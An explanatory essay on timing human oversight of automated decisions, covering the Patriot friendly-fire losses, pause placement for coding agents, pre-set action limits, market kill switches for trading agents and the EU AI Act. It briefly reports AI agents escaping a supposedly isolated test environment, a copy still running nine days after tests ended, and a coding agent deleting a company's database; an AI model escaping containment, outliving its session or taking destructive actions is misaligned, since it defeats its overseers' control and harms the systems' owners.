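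Radar interference then made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because a battery's computer was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The officer hadn't realised that ending the pause would launch a missile. A longer pause wouldn't have corrected that misunderstanding, but a separate "fire" command might have.

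The Army general responsible for air defence later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A five-second minimum time to object doesn't help crews stay alert during the long periods when nothing happens.

### What else needs time

ARI's minimum concerns the seconds an operator needs to think. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) argues that speed also changes the kind of decision being made. His examples are automated judgements about people, such as credit scores and the removal of posts from social media.

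Evidence can take time to appear. A post that threatens to kill somebody looks serious until later messages show that the target is a friend who lured the sender to a surprise party. A program that classifies the post in the first second doesn't have that evidence, however good the program is. The Patriot crew were in a similar position, since the Tornado's next movements would probably have shown that it wasn't a missile.

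Speed also lets a program check an act before it is complete. A filter can block a post before other people see it, rather than leaving someone to punish it afterward. That can stop real harm, but if the rule is badly written, the filter enforces the mistake every time, and nobody can let a harmless breach pass.

Faster judgements can also be more frequent. A lender that reviews a borrower once a year sees her whole record, while a lender that updates her score after every payment may react to a single late payment. This gives her less time to notice that she is in trouble and recover. Approvers need time to refuse a decision, but the people it affects also need time to understand it before they can challenge it.

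Susser doesn't think slower is always better. The US Constitution guarantees defendants a speedy trial, even though a court could sometimes learn more by taking longer. How long a decision should take depends on what it is for, which is a reason to doubt that one minimum time could suit every decision.

### Pausing at the right step

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) propose choosing where an AI agent pauses instead of fixing how long it pauses. In their example, an agent picks a software component and builds other parts of the program around it without asking. By the time a developer reviews the work, changing the component means redoing much of the rest. They suggest pausing the agent before consequential decisions like this and letting it make the others without pausing.

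Suppose an agent picks a component five minutes into a one-hour job. If the developer rejects it at the end, 55 minutes of the agent's work are wasted. If the agent pauses instead and the developer takes ten minutes to answer, every such job takes ten minutes longer. The pause saves time on average if the developer would reject more than about 18% of these choices.

If the pause comes too early, the developer may not know enough yet to judge the choice. Reichel and colleagues also accept that frequent interruptions could cause delay without improving anything.

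Nobody has tested deliberate pacing for agents. The proposal draws on a review of 20 sources about slowing down software development, most of which assume that people write the code. Reichel and colleagues plan to interview developers, study recordings of their work, and compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards. They want to measure whether developers recognise problems in time, and how much attention and rework the pauses require.

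### Limits set in advance

When people can't decide quickly enough, they can set limits in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how this could work for programs that write, defend and test software. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", the set of actions a program may take at full speed. People must be able to reverse any action in the envelope within a time the organisation can tolerate, and they check a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if there is no time to wait, the program may not take it.

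Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it, as with the clerk's refusal window and her response time. When the window is too short, a person can't approve each action, so the choice is between letting the program act within limits set in advance and not automating. Ghanem also considers how serious a mistake would be, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the program's inputs.

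| Action | Most freedom Ghanem allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and rank security alerts | The program acts alone | People check whether the ranking drifts |
| Block a suspicious source of traffic | The program acts within limits | The block expires by itself |
| Disconnect a working server | The program acts within limits | Somebody has tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
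| Run an attack test on a live system | A person approves each target | The test has a time limit and somebody can halt it |
| Change the limits | A person always decides | The person in charge is independent of the team that builds or runs the models |

The best argument for limits is that they work even when nobody is watching. If a program can block a customer for at most 15 minutes, a customer it wrongly blocks loses no more than 15 minutes, whether or not anyone notices. Ghanem also predicts, but hasn't tested, that when there are many actions, checking a sample of them will catch more mistakes than asking a person to approve each one.

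In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro applies the same idea to weapons. Suppose soldiers have a report that a white van is carrying explosives, and a white van appears. Soldiers who fire may kill civilians, but holding fire may let an attack happen. Santoro argues that commanders and lawmakers should decide beforehand how to weigh these two mistakes against each other, because a frightened and tired soldier won't do it consistently. If the soldier relies on cues such as the van's movements, engineers can program the system to use them too.

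The usual objection is that combat is too varied for this. Santoro replies that a situation too new for a model trained on a lot of data is probably also too new for one person under extreme time pressure. That is persuasive when the operator has only the information on the system's screen, but weaker when the operator knows something else, for example that a wedding is taking place in the next village.

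### Who notices when the limits are wrong

The Patriot's classification criteria were limits that people had set in advance. They were too broad, and the machine applied them consistently. Nobody on the crew broke a rule, so a compliance check wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Santoro wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of judging each shot. This works when there are many actions to compare. Suppose a program blocks 1,000 sources of traffic a day and one block in five is a mistake. An auditor who checks 50 of the blocks on the first day will find about ten mistakes, and the blocked customers will already have their connections back.

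Weapons often fire too rarely for operators to spot a pattern of mistakes. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 missile-defence engagements in the 2003 war destroyed friendly aircraft. If one shot in five is a mistake, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first five shots include none. By the time a pattern appears, people have already died, so better evidence would have to come from tests before use, such as running the Patriot's criteria against the flight paths of friendly aircraft returning to base.

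Ghanem divides oversight between a supervisor, who watches the program, can stop it, and checks samples, and an owner, who sets the limits and answers for the results. Ghanem also suggests planting known faults to see whether reviewers catch them, and comparing how often they overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. The comparison would reveal a reviewer who never overrules the machine despite its mistakes, and so isn't really reviewing it.

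Limits also need a date for the next review, which Citigroup's loosened price limit lacked, and they have to hold in practice. Ghanem would let a program run attacks against an isolated copy of a system, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

### A stop for the whole system

Even if every firm sets sensible limits for its own machines, the machines may do damage together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this problem for financial markets in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). If many AI agents respond to the same event in the same way, they could make a fall in prices worse. Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

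Breeden doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. She suggested studying whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to simulate what makes agents act as a herd.

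The best argument for a market-wide stop is that no single firm can see the whole problem. A risk manager may see the firm's agent selling a reasonable amount without knowing that 50 other firms' agents are selling too.

Choosing what should trigger the stop is difficult. Existing circuit breakers respond to a fall in prices, whether faulty agents or bad news caused it. A trigger based on the agents' behaviour would require exchanges to know which orders come from agents. A stop that applied only to agents could make things worse, as the trading firms' separate stops did in May 2010. A stop for everyone avoids this but also blocks people who urgently need to sell, and traders may rush to sell before it comes.

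Stopping every copy of an AI model can also take a long time. OpenAI found a copy still running nine days after it ended its attack tests in July 2026.

Authorities could automate their own responses as well. If agents sell within minutes, a central bank that waits for a committee to meet may lend too late. It could instead announce that it will lend against certain bonds whenever their price falls by a set amount within an hour. But firms that expect this help may take more risk, and the central bank would have to choose that threshold before it knew what the next crisis looked like.

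Breeden also discussed payments that AI agents make for customers. Open questions include how people consent to many transactions at once and who pays for mistakes. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change for agents.

### Keeping the machine out of use

Some actions are irreversible, too fast for a person to refuse, and hard to check independently. Ghanem's rule bars the machine from taking any action that fits neither the limits nor the approval queue. The advantage is that this protection doesn't depend on anybody noticing a mistake in time.

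EU law may have a similar effect on some AI agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace.

Critics of this approach stress what people lose. ARI opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because a weapon that needs approval may stop working when the enemy jams its communications. In software, Ghanem points to a 2025 US government competition in which programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Forbidding such programs because nobody can review each step would leave more flaws for attackers to find.

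A ban on using a feature is also hard to maintain once the feature exists. When the US Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from a system designed to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but the Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed the automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast for people to handle step by step. Hawley says the Army came away trusting the mode too much. He warned in 1992 against relying on it, 11 years before the two friendly aircraft were lost.

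### What the law requires now

Four sets of rules cover much of this ground. None of them guarantees a person a number of seconds to object.

| Rule | What it requires | Length of time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and to intervene in them or stop them | None for human review |
| EU rules for algorithmic trading | Firms must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately | Alerts within five seconds; none for the person's response |
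| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | None |

EU trading rules require a firm's software to raise an alert within five seconds, but somebody still has to act on it, as Citigroup's mistaken order showed in 2022. The SEC's rule relies on limits set in advance. Such a limit is useless if nobody connects it to the trading program, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

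Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. Santoro points out that it also doesn't specify when people should exercise their judgment. ARI and Santoro can therefore both claim to fill this gap, ARI with a minimum time before each attack and Santoro with decisions made during design.

Article 14 also says that the people overseeing a system should be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. It sets a consent rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, generally requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the article's duties don't apply yet. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027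 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues say that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but they don't list coding agents, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because people build agents to work largely without human involvement.

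Technical standards will give companies more detail on how to comply with Article 14. The draft that covers human oversight hadn't reached public consultation by early 2026, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. A required review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer would fit better in a standard than in the Act, because different systems need different limits.
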